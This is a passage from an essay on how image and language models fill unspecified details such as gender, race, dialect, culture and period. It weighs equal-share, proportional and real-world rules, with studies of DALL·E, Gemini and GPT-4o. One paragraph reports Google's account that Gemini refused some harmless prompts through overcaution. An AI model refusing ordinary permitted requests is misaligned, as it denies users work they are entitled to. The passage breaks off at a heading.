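The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, offered two answers. Both depend on what would be true if somebody told the story as known fact. The first uses the possible worlds where that happens and which otherwise differ least from ours, so Holmes has a liver because people in our world do. The second replaces our world with the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that Kendall Walton later described two similar rules that don't use possible worlds. His reality principle fills gaps with what would be true if the events of the story had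 really happened, and his mutual belief principle fills them with what the author's society openly believed would be true.

Each of Lewis's answers gives odd results. If Napoleon had 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, the first answer makes that true in the Holmes stories as well. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed someone. The real species that Doyle probably had in mind can't climb ropes, so the first answer implies that Holmes got the case wrong. The second answer avoids both results, because nobody had a belief about Napoleon's hair count and Doyle's readers accepted the snake. But it makes it true in many Victorian novels that women are markedly inferior to men, even where the author never mentions the subject, because the community believed it.

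The Victorian example carries over to generated characters. Suppose that everyone in a society openly believes that doctors are men, although half of them are women. A system that filled gaps from shared belief would make its doctors men, while one that filled them from reality would have no reason to. For doctors, reality looks like the better guide. It helps less with a portrait of a wizard, because there are no real wizards and the beard and pointed hat come from convention. The Encyclopedia makes the same point about zombies, which shuffle instead of running because that is the convention in zombie stories. Walton concluded that the two principles are only rules of thumb and that no single principle governs the practice.

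However, both principles were meant to determine what is true in one finished story, not how often a trait should appear across many. Where real people differ, the principles often leave the matter open. Holmes has a liver, but the stories don't make it true that his liver is average-sized. A story that includes only the sentence "the doctor arrived late" doesn't settle whether the doctor is a man or a woman, even if the reader knows that 38.7% of American doctors are women. The principles fill in only what practically all doctors have in common. A picture has to show one kind of doctor or another, and a rule that 38.7% of the doctors in generated pictures should be women goes beyond what Lewis and Walton proposed.

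Fiction also doesn't seem to need the added requirement of matching the real world. An invented doctor, like the imaginary judge, has no true gender to get wrong, and novelists don't have to make their doctors representative of real ones.

### Where accuracy does govern

Readers are entitled to rely on a history for factual accuracy that a novel need not have. Critics fault Macaulay's *The History of England* for bias and departures from fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but similar departures don't lessen the value of *War and Peace* as a novel.

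If somebody asks a language model what share of American chief executives are women, the only good answer is the measured one, about 33%, and even people who disapprove of that number need to know it. The question specifies the population, so the model doesn't have to choose one.

Similarly, a researcher running a simulation might generate 1,000 imaginary patients to test a hospital's appointment system, or imaginary survey participants to try out a questionnaire. The wrong mix of people will give misleading results, and the right mix depends on the simulation's purpose. A test of the appointment system should reflect the hospital's patients, while a simulation of its staffing should reflect the people who work there. Simulating staffing is the sort of aim that Zheng and colleagues say would justify using present job-holders.

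A historical setting also narrows the choice, since the Russian figures don't apply to a request for a doctor in Boston in 1960. A picture of an American medical school's class of 1952 that showed equal numbers of men and women would mislead a student about who could become a doctor then. A portrait of one woman from that class wouldn't be false, because some women did graduate. Proportions matter in a picture of a group or a set of pictures, such as the illustrations in a textbook, but a picture of one person need only show someone who could have been there. Some of these standards apply to fiction too, since a historical novel needs to be more or less right about much of its setting.

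A request doesn't always reveal which kind of work it is for. A teacher making a poster about careers and a journalist illustrating an article about who works in hospitals may both type "a doctor". Matching the workforce's demographics is a reasonable standard for the journalist, because readers may take the pictures as information about the workforce. The teacher may instead want every child in the class to be able to imagine having the job.

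## Is it neutral to diversify on purpose?

A teacher who wants every child in the class to be able to imagine being a doctor needs a poster that shows many kinds of people, even if it doesn't match workforce statistics. A developer can make this kind of variety the default by varying gender, skin tone and other attributes whenever a prompt leaves them open. The simplest version gives every category an equal share of the pictures, which is neutral in the "no group favoured" sense.

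There is a strong case for deliberate variety, because small groups easily disappear under the other rules. If a group makes up 2% of the people a system draws, someone who generates 20 pictures has a 67% chance of seeing none of its members (0.98²⁰), and sharpening raises that chance. When nearly every "person" belongs to one group, that group comes to stand for people in general, and users have to ask specifically for anyone else. Deliberate variety removes that burden. It also keeps a system from repeatedly drawing nurses as women and installers as men. And a developer who gives every category the same share doesn't need census data or have to decide which population's census to use.

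There is also a philosophical argument for equal shares, based on the principle of indifference. When we have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, it seems sensible to treat them alike, as we do when we give each face of an unfamiliar die a one-in-six chance. The words "a judge" give no reason to draw a woman rather than a man, or the reverse.

### Equal shares for unequal groups

Suppose a country has three groups, A, B and C, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its people. Equal shares give each group a third of the pictures. Because A has six times as many people as C, each member of C counts six times as much as each member of A.

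Now suppose somebody divides A into two groups of 30%, perhaps because its members speak two languages. There are then four categories, and each gets a quarter.

| Group | Share of people | Share of pictures with three categories | Share of pictures after A is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 33% | 25% |

C's share has fallen from 33% to 25%, while the former group A's has risen from 33% to 50%, and only the way people are grouped has changed. Jalal and colleagues proved that equal accuracy has the same weakness when photographs are restored.

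Equal representation for unequal groups can still be a reasonable policy, but it isn't neutral. Each American state has two senators, whatever its population. People defend this as a protection for small states, but it favors them over large states like California. Likewise, a developer who gives each category the same share favors small categories over large ones, and also accepts the choice of categories made by whoever drew up the list.

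Real lists of racial categories differ in this way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, sorted faces with FairFace, a program with seven racial categories: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Equal shares on that list would make 43% of the people Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian. If the list instead had one Asian category beside white, Black and Latino, equal shares would give those same groups 25% in total.

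The case for equal shares is strongest for gender. Men and women are about equally numerous in most countries, so giving each group half of the pictures also gives each person about the same weight. But an even split leaves out non-binary people, and adding them as a third category with an equal share cuts the shares of men and women from half to a third each. An even split in pictures of nurses is also more useful to someone who wants children to consider nursing than to someone illustrating an article about who works as a nurse. So the split is neutral between men and women, which may well be the neutrality that matters most here, but it isn't neutral between every category or every purpose.

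### Bertrand's paradox

The difficulty with lists is an old one. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. If someone draws one at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? Bertrand gave three answers:

- One third, if they choose the two ends at random along the circle.
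- One half, if they choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles.
- One quarter, if they choose the middle of the chord at random from everywhere inside the circle.

Each method treats all the possibilities as equally likely, but the methods count them differently. We can apply the principle of indifference only after someone has decided which possibilities to treat as equally likely.

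Bertrand's paradox is worse for equal shares than the example of the three groups, because it arises even without a list of categories. Suppose a system places the camera between one and four metres from the judge. If it spreads the distances evenly, a third of the portraits will be from closer than two metres. But a face at two metres looks half as tall as one at one metre, and a face at four metres looks a quarter as tall. If the system instead spreads the height of the face evenly between those limits, the share from closer than two metres is

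(1 − ½) / (1 − ¼) = 2/3.

Both systems vary the same thing as evenly as possible, but one produces twice as many close-ups as the other. Skin tone has the same problem. It varies continuously, so what counts as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin depends on where somebody drew the boundaries.

One reply to Bertrand is that the circle's symmetries favour one of the answers. For instance, a good method should give the same result when the circle is moved slightly or made larger. Even if this works for circles, developers have no comparable symmetry for deciding whether South Asians and East Asians belong in the same category.

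### Varying several things at once

A developer also has to decide which attributes to vary, and whether to vary them separately or in combination. Four portraits showing two white men and two Black women are evenly split by gender and by race, but they include no white women or Black men. To avoid this, the developer can give every combination an equal share. But two genders, seven racial categories and four age bands already make 56 combinations, and showing each one once would take 56 portraits of judges, more than any user will look at.

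Like a grid of four pictures, the list has to leave out most attributes. Wheelchair users may reasonably ask why they aren't on it. Saying that the system treats all groups equally doesn't answer them, because that is true only of the groups its designers thought of.

### DALL·E 2 and the world's population

OpenAI announced the diversity step in DALL·E 2, mentioned earlier, in a tweet on 18 July 2022 (reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*). The company said the pictures now reflected "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it didn't explain how the technique worked.

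New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes an experiment by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who asked DALL·E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". Apparently the software had added the word to the end of the prompt, and the model had drawn it as the sign's text. A similarly unfinished prompt for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts about people, with weights based on the world's population.

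By that account, OpenAI had chosen to match the facts rather than to show equal shares, and its reference population was everyone alive. That choice needs a defence, as any reference population does. The whole world is a defensible choice for a company with users everywhere, but a Norwegian who asked for a firefighter would get very few who looked like the ones in Norway. The figure of 12 also doesn't show that the pictures matched the world, because users would probably have noticed people of diverse backgrounds in any mix that was visibly more varied than the old one.

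The method may also have affected how the added people looked. Zaleska and colleagues found that a different model represents a man differently when the user requests him than when the model adds him unasked. A firefighter whom the software has labelled "black" may therefore look different from a Black firefighter whom the model generates without that label.

Critics had other objections. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias such models had inherited. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture that had produced the training data. Her point is right as far as it goes, but a company can still decide whom its image generator draws, even though it can't decide who becomes a firefighter.

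### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people, and it suspended the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate pictures of white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often downplayed or ignored white people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* notes that some critics accused Google's culture of a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw a well-meant attempt gone wrong.

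Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said Google had not meant it to refuse to draw any particular group.

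The critics had several different complaints. The images of Vikings were inaccurate. The refusals to draw white people failed by the standard of deliberate variety itself, because they left a group out. The images of Nazi soldiers were also inaccurate, but they were offensive for a reason unrelated to too much diversity, because they showed members of a group the regime persecuted wearing its uniform. Someone who fully supports deliberate variety could object to all three.

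Raghavan's remedy was that prompts about people in "particular cultural or historical contexts" should get accurate pictures. This is plainly right for German soldiers in 1943. But the phrase "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, so software that only checks for racial words would class it as underspecified. The system has to infer what the words imply. It also has to judge how strongly they imply it, because nearly every prompt has some cultural context, including one for a dog-walker in Seoul or a football player. Google had to decide how strongly a setting must point to one group before it overrides variety, and Raghavan didn't say in his post where the company would draw that line.

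### How much accuracy does variety cost?

Wan and colleagues used DoFaiR, a test about groups of people in historical events, to measure the problem. They had GPT-4o list events from various periods and cultures, along with the kinds of people who took part. Software then searched Wikipedia for relevant passages, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or genders were present and which made up the largest group. The final test had 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

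The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures showing the faces of each group. They repeated the requests with one of two added instructions, which stood in for hidden additions a developer might make. One instruction was to show people of diverse races or genders. The other was, roughly, to draw as if anyone could have had the role, whatever their race or gender. The researchers then used FairFace to classify the faces.

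The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. The last column shows how many more racial groups an average picture contained than the historical group did, calculated by multiplying the researchers' measure of excess diversity by seven, the number of racial categories.

| Instruction added to the request | Accuracy on the largest group | Accuracy on which groups were present | Extra racial groups per picture |
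|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| People from diverse groups | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone could have the role | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| People from diverse groups, with retrieved facts | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone could have the role, with retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The fall in the first column of percentages is more serious than it looks, because the score also gives credit for every category correctly shown as not the largest. If a group was mostly white and the picture shows it as mostly Black, two of the seven categories are wrong and five are right, so the picture scores 5/7, or 71%. A score of 72% is therefore close to what a model would get by being wrong about the largest category every time, though ties between categories complicate the comparison. The scores without any instruction weren't good either.

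Stable Diffusion's accuracy on which racial groups were present fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% with the first instruction and to 60.8% with the second. The second instruction also reduced DALL·E 3's accuracy on which genders were present, from 78.4% to 69.7%.

Increasing diversity often made the pictures less accurate, but not always. Averaged over both instructions, DALL·E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest of those cases, accuracy held steady or improved, perhaps because some of the original pictures had shown less diversity than there was historically.

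The last two rows of the table show the researchers' remedy. Before DALL·E 3 generated an image, a language model extracted facts about the participants from Wikipedia passages and added them to the prompt. This more than made up for the loss. Asking the language model to "think step by step" without the facts worked less reliably. In some cases it correctly wrote that only men had taken part in an event, then wrote a plan to include women anyway.

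More checking wouldn't make the labels fully reliable, because written histories omit people. A ship may have had Black sailors even if its Wikipedia article never mentions them. A system that takes its facts from such records will sometimes leave out people who were there. For most events this is a smaller error than inventing people, but it still biases the results toward those the records include.

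### What OpenAI has measured since

Systems newer than DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 do better on clear historical cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published with the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, describes a test of prompts such as "The founding fathers", whose results should not vary in race. The people in the new generator's pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. The test applies only when the user doesn't specify the people. Someone who asks for a Black founding father should get one, just as a theatre can cast a Black actor in the role.

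The same document reports how much pictures of one person varied when the prompt was open-ended, as in "a happy person" or "a doctor".

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one racial category in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
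| Evenness of gender, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Evenness of race, from 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The evenness score is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of shares is. For k categories with shares p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k,

which is 0 when everyone is in one category and 1 when all the categories are equal.

The newer system's pictures showed 79% men and 21% women, which would give an evenness of 0.74 if they were scored as a single set, but OpenAI reports 0.27. OpenAI probably calculated the score for each prompt and then averaged. If half the prompts gave only men and half gave only women, the pictures overall would be evenly split, but the average evenness would be zero. So most of the women probably came from a minority of prompts. A developer has to decide whether to aim for variety within a picture, across repeated uses of a prompt or over everything the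 system draws, because a system can do well at one level and badly at another.

Counting the prompts that gave more than one gender is a less demanding test, since one woman among 20 people is enough to pass. This version of deliberate variety seems closer to neutral because it requires only that every group appear, without setting any group's share. But the result depends on how many pictures the tester makes. If 3% of a prompt's pictures show women, the prompt has a 46% chance of passing with 20 pictures and a 95% chance with 100. Somebody also still has to list the groups that must appear.

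OpenAI writes that its data don't suggest a single "correct" balance, and that it doesn't expect its results to reach either end of the scale. It also writes that its future work on gender will focus on increasing both the evenness score and the number of prompts that give more than one gender. A company can want more variety without wanting perfectly equal shares. But the score doesn't define a stopping point, so every step towards 1 counts as an improvement.

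It is also unclear whether evenness is the long-term aim, because the document gives another "eventual goal" of fitting the pictures to each user's location. In a country where nearly everyone belongs to one racial category, that would lower the evenness score. In 2022 OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to reflect the whole world, and the GPT-4o system was still far from that too. About one person in six lives in India, but only 2% of the people the system drew for these prompts were classed as Indian. Within three years, OpenAI has worked towards or proposed representing groups by their share of the world population, in equal shares, and by their share of the local population.

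The newest documents are less informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) give detailed results on blocking sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures, but no figures on gender, race or skin tone. OpenAI may still be measuring these without publishing the results. The April card describes a "thinking" mode that can make several pictures from one prompt and can search the web before drawing, which is similar to Wan and colleagues' remedy. Both features could help with historical accuracy and variety, though the card reports no tests of either.

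Outside audits suggest that this variety doesn't reliably last. In the 2026 audit mentioned earlier, software classified nearly all the people generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white. OpenAI had reported 67% for the model's predecessor the year before, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the prompts were different. The software also classified nearly all the people generated by a Google model as white, two years after the complaints that Gemini wouldn't draw white people.

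### Can a system be both accurate and even?

There is a mathematical limit on combining accuracy with evenness. Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct, and a model gives the correct answer with probability a. The remaining probability, 1 − a, goes to the k − 1 wrong answers. The answers are as evenly spread as they can be when the wrong ones have equal shares, since moving probability from a commoner answer to a rarer one always makes the spread more even. Each wrong answer then has probability (1 − a)/(k − 1), and the evenness score can't be higher than

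[−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log₂ k.

The limit is about 0.47 with two options and 90% accuracy, and about 0.68 with four options and 70% accuracy. A score of 1 is possible only if the model is no more accurate than guessing.

This limit applies only to repeated answers to the same question, so it doesn't show that every developer must trade facts against fairness. If someone asks whether men or women live longer on average, the correct answer is women, and a model shouldn't say "men" half the time for balance. A request for a portrait of a doctor has no single correct answer, so varying the portraits doesn't make the model less accurate. A model that can tell the two requests apart can be accurate about the first and varied about the second. GPT-4o's image generator produced more variety than DALL·E 3 for open prompts and made fewer mistakes about the founding fathers. The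 limit allows both improvements because they involved different prompts.

Matching pictures to real shares may conflict little with variety, because it rules out variety only where the real shares are lopsided. In the United States, 38.7% of doctors are women, so pictures of doctors that match this share have an evenness score of 0.96, where 1 is an even split. American nurses are 91% women, so the score for matching pictures of nurses is 0.44.

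The limit does matter when the same words can express both kinds of request, as when the teacher and the journalist both type "a nurse". If the system can't tell the two requests apart, it has to use one mix for both. The closer that mix is to equal shares, the more it helps the teacher and misleads the journalist's readers. Better detection of factual questions won't help when the prompt contains no clue to which is meant, although asking the user might.

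### When fairness means noticing the difference

Variety can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In 1957, nine Black students enrolled at the previously all-white Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the governor sent soldiers to keep them out. A picture that made the nine students racially diverse would remove the injustice from the story and be unfair to them, even if it improved the system's evenness score.

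The same is true of some rules about real people. British law lets Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without helmets. A law that treated every rider the same way would force some Sikhs to choose between their religion and riding. A language model trained never to distinguish between religious groups might give a Sikh rider the wrong advice. Treating people fairly sometimes requires noticing which group they belong to, so a system that ignores groups, or mixes them evenly whatever the subject, isn't automatically fair.

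Stereotypes also rely on noticing differences. Someone who draws only women as nurses has noticed that most nurses are women. The two cases differ in whether the group matters to what the user asked for. The events at Little Rock were historic because the students were Black, but a nurse can be a man or a woman. OpenAI's test of historical accuracy relies on a similar judgement. It includes "A stereotypical Indian person" among the prompts whose results shouldn't vary. That makes sense only because the user asked for a stereotype, and the same standard would be a poor one for "an Indian person".

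This suggests a reasonable working rule, to vary an attribute unless changing it would make the image a picture of something else. The rule works for the firefighter and the founding fathers, and most people on either side of the argument about Gemini could probably accept it. It is less helpful for a Viking, a medieval queen or a surgeon in 1970, where an unusual person is possible but a crowd of them would mislead. In these cases the developer will make mistakes whatever it does, and has to choose between showing people who are unlikely to have been there and leaving out some who were.

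## Do the same arguments hold for dialect, culture and era?

The rules so far have mostly divided pictures among groups of people, but many defaults don't concern people. A model writing a story about a judge has to choose a spelling convention, and it may also have to choose what she eats for breakfast and which side the steering wheel is on in the car outside the court. A developer can't settle these details by counting the people in each group, and it isn't always clear what to count instead.

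### Which English?

English text can leave out a judge's gender, but only short passages can avoid regional spelling and vocabulary. "The judge read the verdict" is equally correct in London and Chicago, but a longer text will eventually need *colour* or *color*, and *flat* or *apartment*. It will also sound formal or casual throughout.

Standard English, the variety that schools teach and newspapers print, is not a neutral default, although most people who read English can follow it. It seems to belong to nobody because, as Fleisig, Smith and colleagues point out in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), no real community speaks it. But any standard is closer to some people's speech than to others'. Someone who speaks Jamaican English at home has to change more to write standard English than most people in Ohio do. A writer also has to choose between at least two standards with worldwide prestige,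 American and British.

A developer could avoid choosing a standard by using whichever English is most common in the training data. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tracked 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six text collections they checked, with an average share of 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. In 21 datasets that developers use after the main training, 76% of the forms counted were American.

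They then had ten language models answer questions in about 50 words, and used a program to classify each answer as American or British from its phrasing. When the instructions were to write "English", the program labelled 66% to 79% of the answers American, depending on the model and the questions. When the instructions were to write British English, it still labelled 30% to 70% American. Many of those answers may have looked normal to a British reader, because the program has to pick a label even for an answer with nothing distinctive in it. But its mistakes probably don't explain all of the American labels, since the paper's accuracy figures imply that it mislabels only about 10% of British news articles.

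By the same measure, the six collections were 72% to 80% American. If they resemble what the models learned from, the models reproduce their data fairly closely, without much sharpening. But the data reflect who publishes in English, which differs from who speaks it. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues note in *DialectLLM* (2026) that more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers don't use standard American English. A rule that matched the share of speakers who use each dialect would therefore produce standard American English less than a fifth of the time.

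### Answering people in their own English

Mirroring looks fairer than either rule, because every user gets the same treatment and no variety is the default for everyone. Older models rarely mirrored users. Fleisig and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties, then counted each variety's characteristic features in the messages and in the replies. The replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages for American English, 72% for British English, 16% for Indian English, and between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English.

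Telling the model to imitate the sender didn't solve the problem. Native speakers rated GPT-3.5's imitations as more stereotyped than its ordinary replies and as showing less understanding of the message. They rated GPT-4's imitations as warmer than GPT-3.5's and as showing better understanding, but also as even more stereotyped.

Work by Oh and colleagues suggests why imitating a dialect goes wrong. They asked native speakers, linguists where possible, to mark which features in a reference list of dialect grammar a chatbot should use. Depending on the dialect, the annotators ruled out up to 90% of the list, including features that are common in speech, such as the *like* in "I am, like, really tired". An earlier method for generating Irish English had produced "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic.

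Mirroring also depends on recognising the dialect. The best models among the 17 that Oh and colleagues tested identified it only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% for Canadian English. A model needs to recognise the user's dialect even if it replies in another one. A British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, not trousers. The assistant has to understand that, but it can reply in any English the customer reads.

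Speakers of a dialect disagree about whether a model should mirror it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a language model to use African American English. They most often preferred mainstream American English or a switch that let them choose. They found automatic matching more acceptable in text messages and preferred mainstream English in email. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans rated African American English text written by models that had been given real examples to copy. They judged it about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans talking, and didn't find it mocking.

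The reactions in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) were more mixed. One participant called a chatbot's attempt at slang "almost disrespectful", while others were curious to see a reply in their own variety. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), chatbots that wrote African American English did no better than those that wrote standard English, even with people who speak African American English. In spoken conversations, however, participants preferred an African American voice. Those participants were judging other people's conversations, so they may have reacted differently from someone the chatbot was addressing.

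Whether mirroring a user's dialect comes across as courtesy or mockery seems to depend on the quality of the imitation, the setting and the reader. A developer who makes mirroring the default has to guess all three. Even then, later training may push the model away from mirroring. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, are biased against African American English.

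### Mixing the varieties

A developer who doesn't want to favour any variety of English could have the software choose between them at random. If it chose each spelling separately, with a 76% chance of the American form, a text with ten such words would be consistently American only 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰), and nearly all other texts would mix the two forms. To keep the spelling consistent, the software has to choose once per text.

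Giving each variety of English an equal share of a model's replies requires a list of varieties. Oh and colleagues list nine, defined mostly by country. Scotland has its own entry beside Britain, while speakers from Nigeria's Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa communities share one. If each entry got an equal share, a user in Texas would get American English in one reply out of nine.

A developer can therefore state proportional, real-world and equal-share rules for dialect, but it is hard to see who would benefit from them. A child may benefit from seeing varied pictures of doctors, but someone reading a letter gains nothing from another person's letter being in Singaporean English.

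There is a strong practical case for a narrower rule, which is to keep the spelling of the document the user is working on. A writer whose draft has *colour* in the first paragraph almost certainly wants *colour* in the second. Copying a spelling, unlike copying slang, rarely comes across as mimicry. But the rule doesn't help when the user's message has no distinctive spelling, so the model still needs another default for those cases.

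### Whose breakfast?

Hutchinson and colleagues give the prompts "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" and "a man counting money in a car", which seem complete but leave out details that a picture has to show. What counts as breakfast, or as a pet, differs from place to place. Institutions regulate how banknotes and licence plates look and which side the steering wheel is on. A picture can hide the licence plate, but a clearly visible banknote must be either a particular country's currency or made up.

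Whether a picture looks culture-free depends partly on the viewer. Someone who grew up with white wedding dresses may not notice that a bride in white reflects a particular culture. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) describes what image models draw from a bare noun as "neutral, culture-agnostic prototypes", but these may look neutral only to some viewers. Some pictures do carry fewer cultural clues than others. A boiled egg, for example, would pass for breakfast in many countries.

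Measurements suggest the default is often American. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open image models by having them draw houses, meals, brides and other subjects in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and again with no country named. Software scored how similar the sets of pictures were. The most similar pair was the pictures with no country and the American ones, at 0.892, followed by China and Korea, at 0.888. The test included no European country, so "American" may partly mean "Western".

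*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares the attitudes that pictures express, such as acceptance of unequal power. When prompts named no country, pictures from six image systems were generally closer to those for the United States than to those for China.

Many commercial systems rewrite the user's prompt first, as *Lens* does, usually without showing the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied this step in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first with no country and then with each of 31 combinations of country and language. In all three systems, naming the United States changed the rewritten prompt least. Language may account for part of this, because the United States prompts and the prompts with no country were both in English.

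Naming other countries often brought in clichés. For Finland, the rewriting software kept adding words such as "snow" and "birch", even to prompts about advertising or politics, and for Egypt it added pyramids and sphinxes. To test whether the rewriting affected the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos became characteristic of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the image models produced some clichés even with the original prompts.

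These results weaken the usual advice that users who dislike the default can name a country. Americans who ask for a living room will probably get something familiar without specifying a country, while Finns who add "in Finland" may get a picture with a lot of snow. Urman and colleagues measured distance from the default, but they didn't adopt a target distribution or specify what a better picture of Finland would contain. They argue that researchers should work this out with people from that culture.

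### Does the language of the prompt decide?

A system could infer the country from the language of the prompt. *Where Culture Fades* counts a picture as culturally consistent if its details fit the society associated with that language. Guessing the country this way is sensible for Finnish, but a Spanish prompt could come from Mexico or Spain, an English prompt could come from Nigeria, and many people write prompts in a language they don't speak at home.

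Current systems don't follow the rule reliably. *Whose Values Are Generated?* found that naming a country changed the pictures more than switching between English and Chinese did. Naming China made the pictures show more acceptance of unequal power, by about the same amount in both languages. Even so, all six systems leaned towards equality in both languages.

The news site Infobae reports that researchers at the Universidad Europea in Spain prompted four image systems in English and Spanish for portraits of women. Most of the women were young, thin and white in both languages, but the English prompts gave more varied results. Adobe's Firefly, for example, included Black and Latina women when prompted in English but produced a narrower range of women in Spanish. The comparison between languages is rough because the 359 portraits amount to only two or three for each combination of system and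 prompt.

### What would a fair share of weddings be?

To apply the real-world rule, a developer has to decide what to count. Counting weddings would make a large share of the pictures Indian or Chinese. Giving each country an equal share would produce as many pictures of weddings in Iceland as in India, and the developer would still have to divide India's share among Hindu, Muslim, Sikh, Christian and other ceremonies. Urman and colleagues' 31 combinations include three for Switzerland, one for each of three languages. That is reasonable for a test, but giving each combination an equal share would set about a tenth of the pictured weddings in Switzerland.

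Proportional sampling needs no such list, but it reproduces whichever weddings people photographed, put online and captioned in a language the developer kept.

The steering wheel can be on only two sides, so an even split is easy to define, but there is little reason to want one. If the model chose each detail separately, it would sometimes show a driver holding yen in a car with a Texan licence plate. As with spelling, it has to choose one place and make the other details match it.

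If the picture is for a driving lesson, the steering wheel should clearly be on the same side as in the car the learner will drive. A mistake could confuse the learner and perhaps cause an accident. The picture's purpose therefore determines the best answer, regardless of how common each side is.

### The past in pictures

A prompt that gives no date still produces a picture of some period. *Exposing Blindspots* reports that all five models produced modern-looking pictures when the prompt named either no country or the United States. For most other countries, the models tended to make houses, landmarks and religious rituals look traditional. Naming a country may therefore also change the period a picture appears to show.

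Adding a date to a prompt introduces its own defaults. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". The prompts covered 100 activities in ten periods and didn't specify a visual style. The table shows the most common style for some of those periods, with its share of the pictures. "Monochrome" means black-and-white photography.

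| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% |
| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% |
| 1930s | Monochrome, 77% | Monochrome, 79% | Monochrome, 73% |
| 1990s | Photograph, 95% | Photograph, 96% | Illustration, 50% |
| 21st century | Photograph, 84% | Photograph, 94% | Illustration, 83% |

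This is probably because the models learned what each period looks like from the pictures that survive from it. Photography did not exist in the 17th century, and most photographs from the 1930s don't show the colours people saw. Even when the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealistic pictures of the 17th century, 83% were engravings.

Image models also put modern objects in pictures of the past. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found generated pictures with headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Software flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. These rates are approximate, because the software agreed with human judges only 75% of the time.

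### An equal share of centuries

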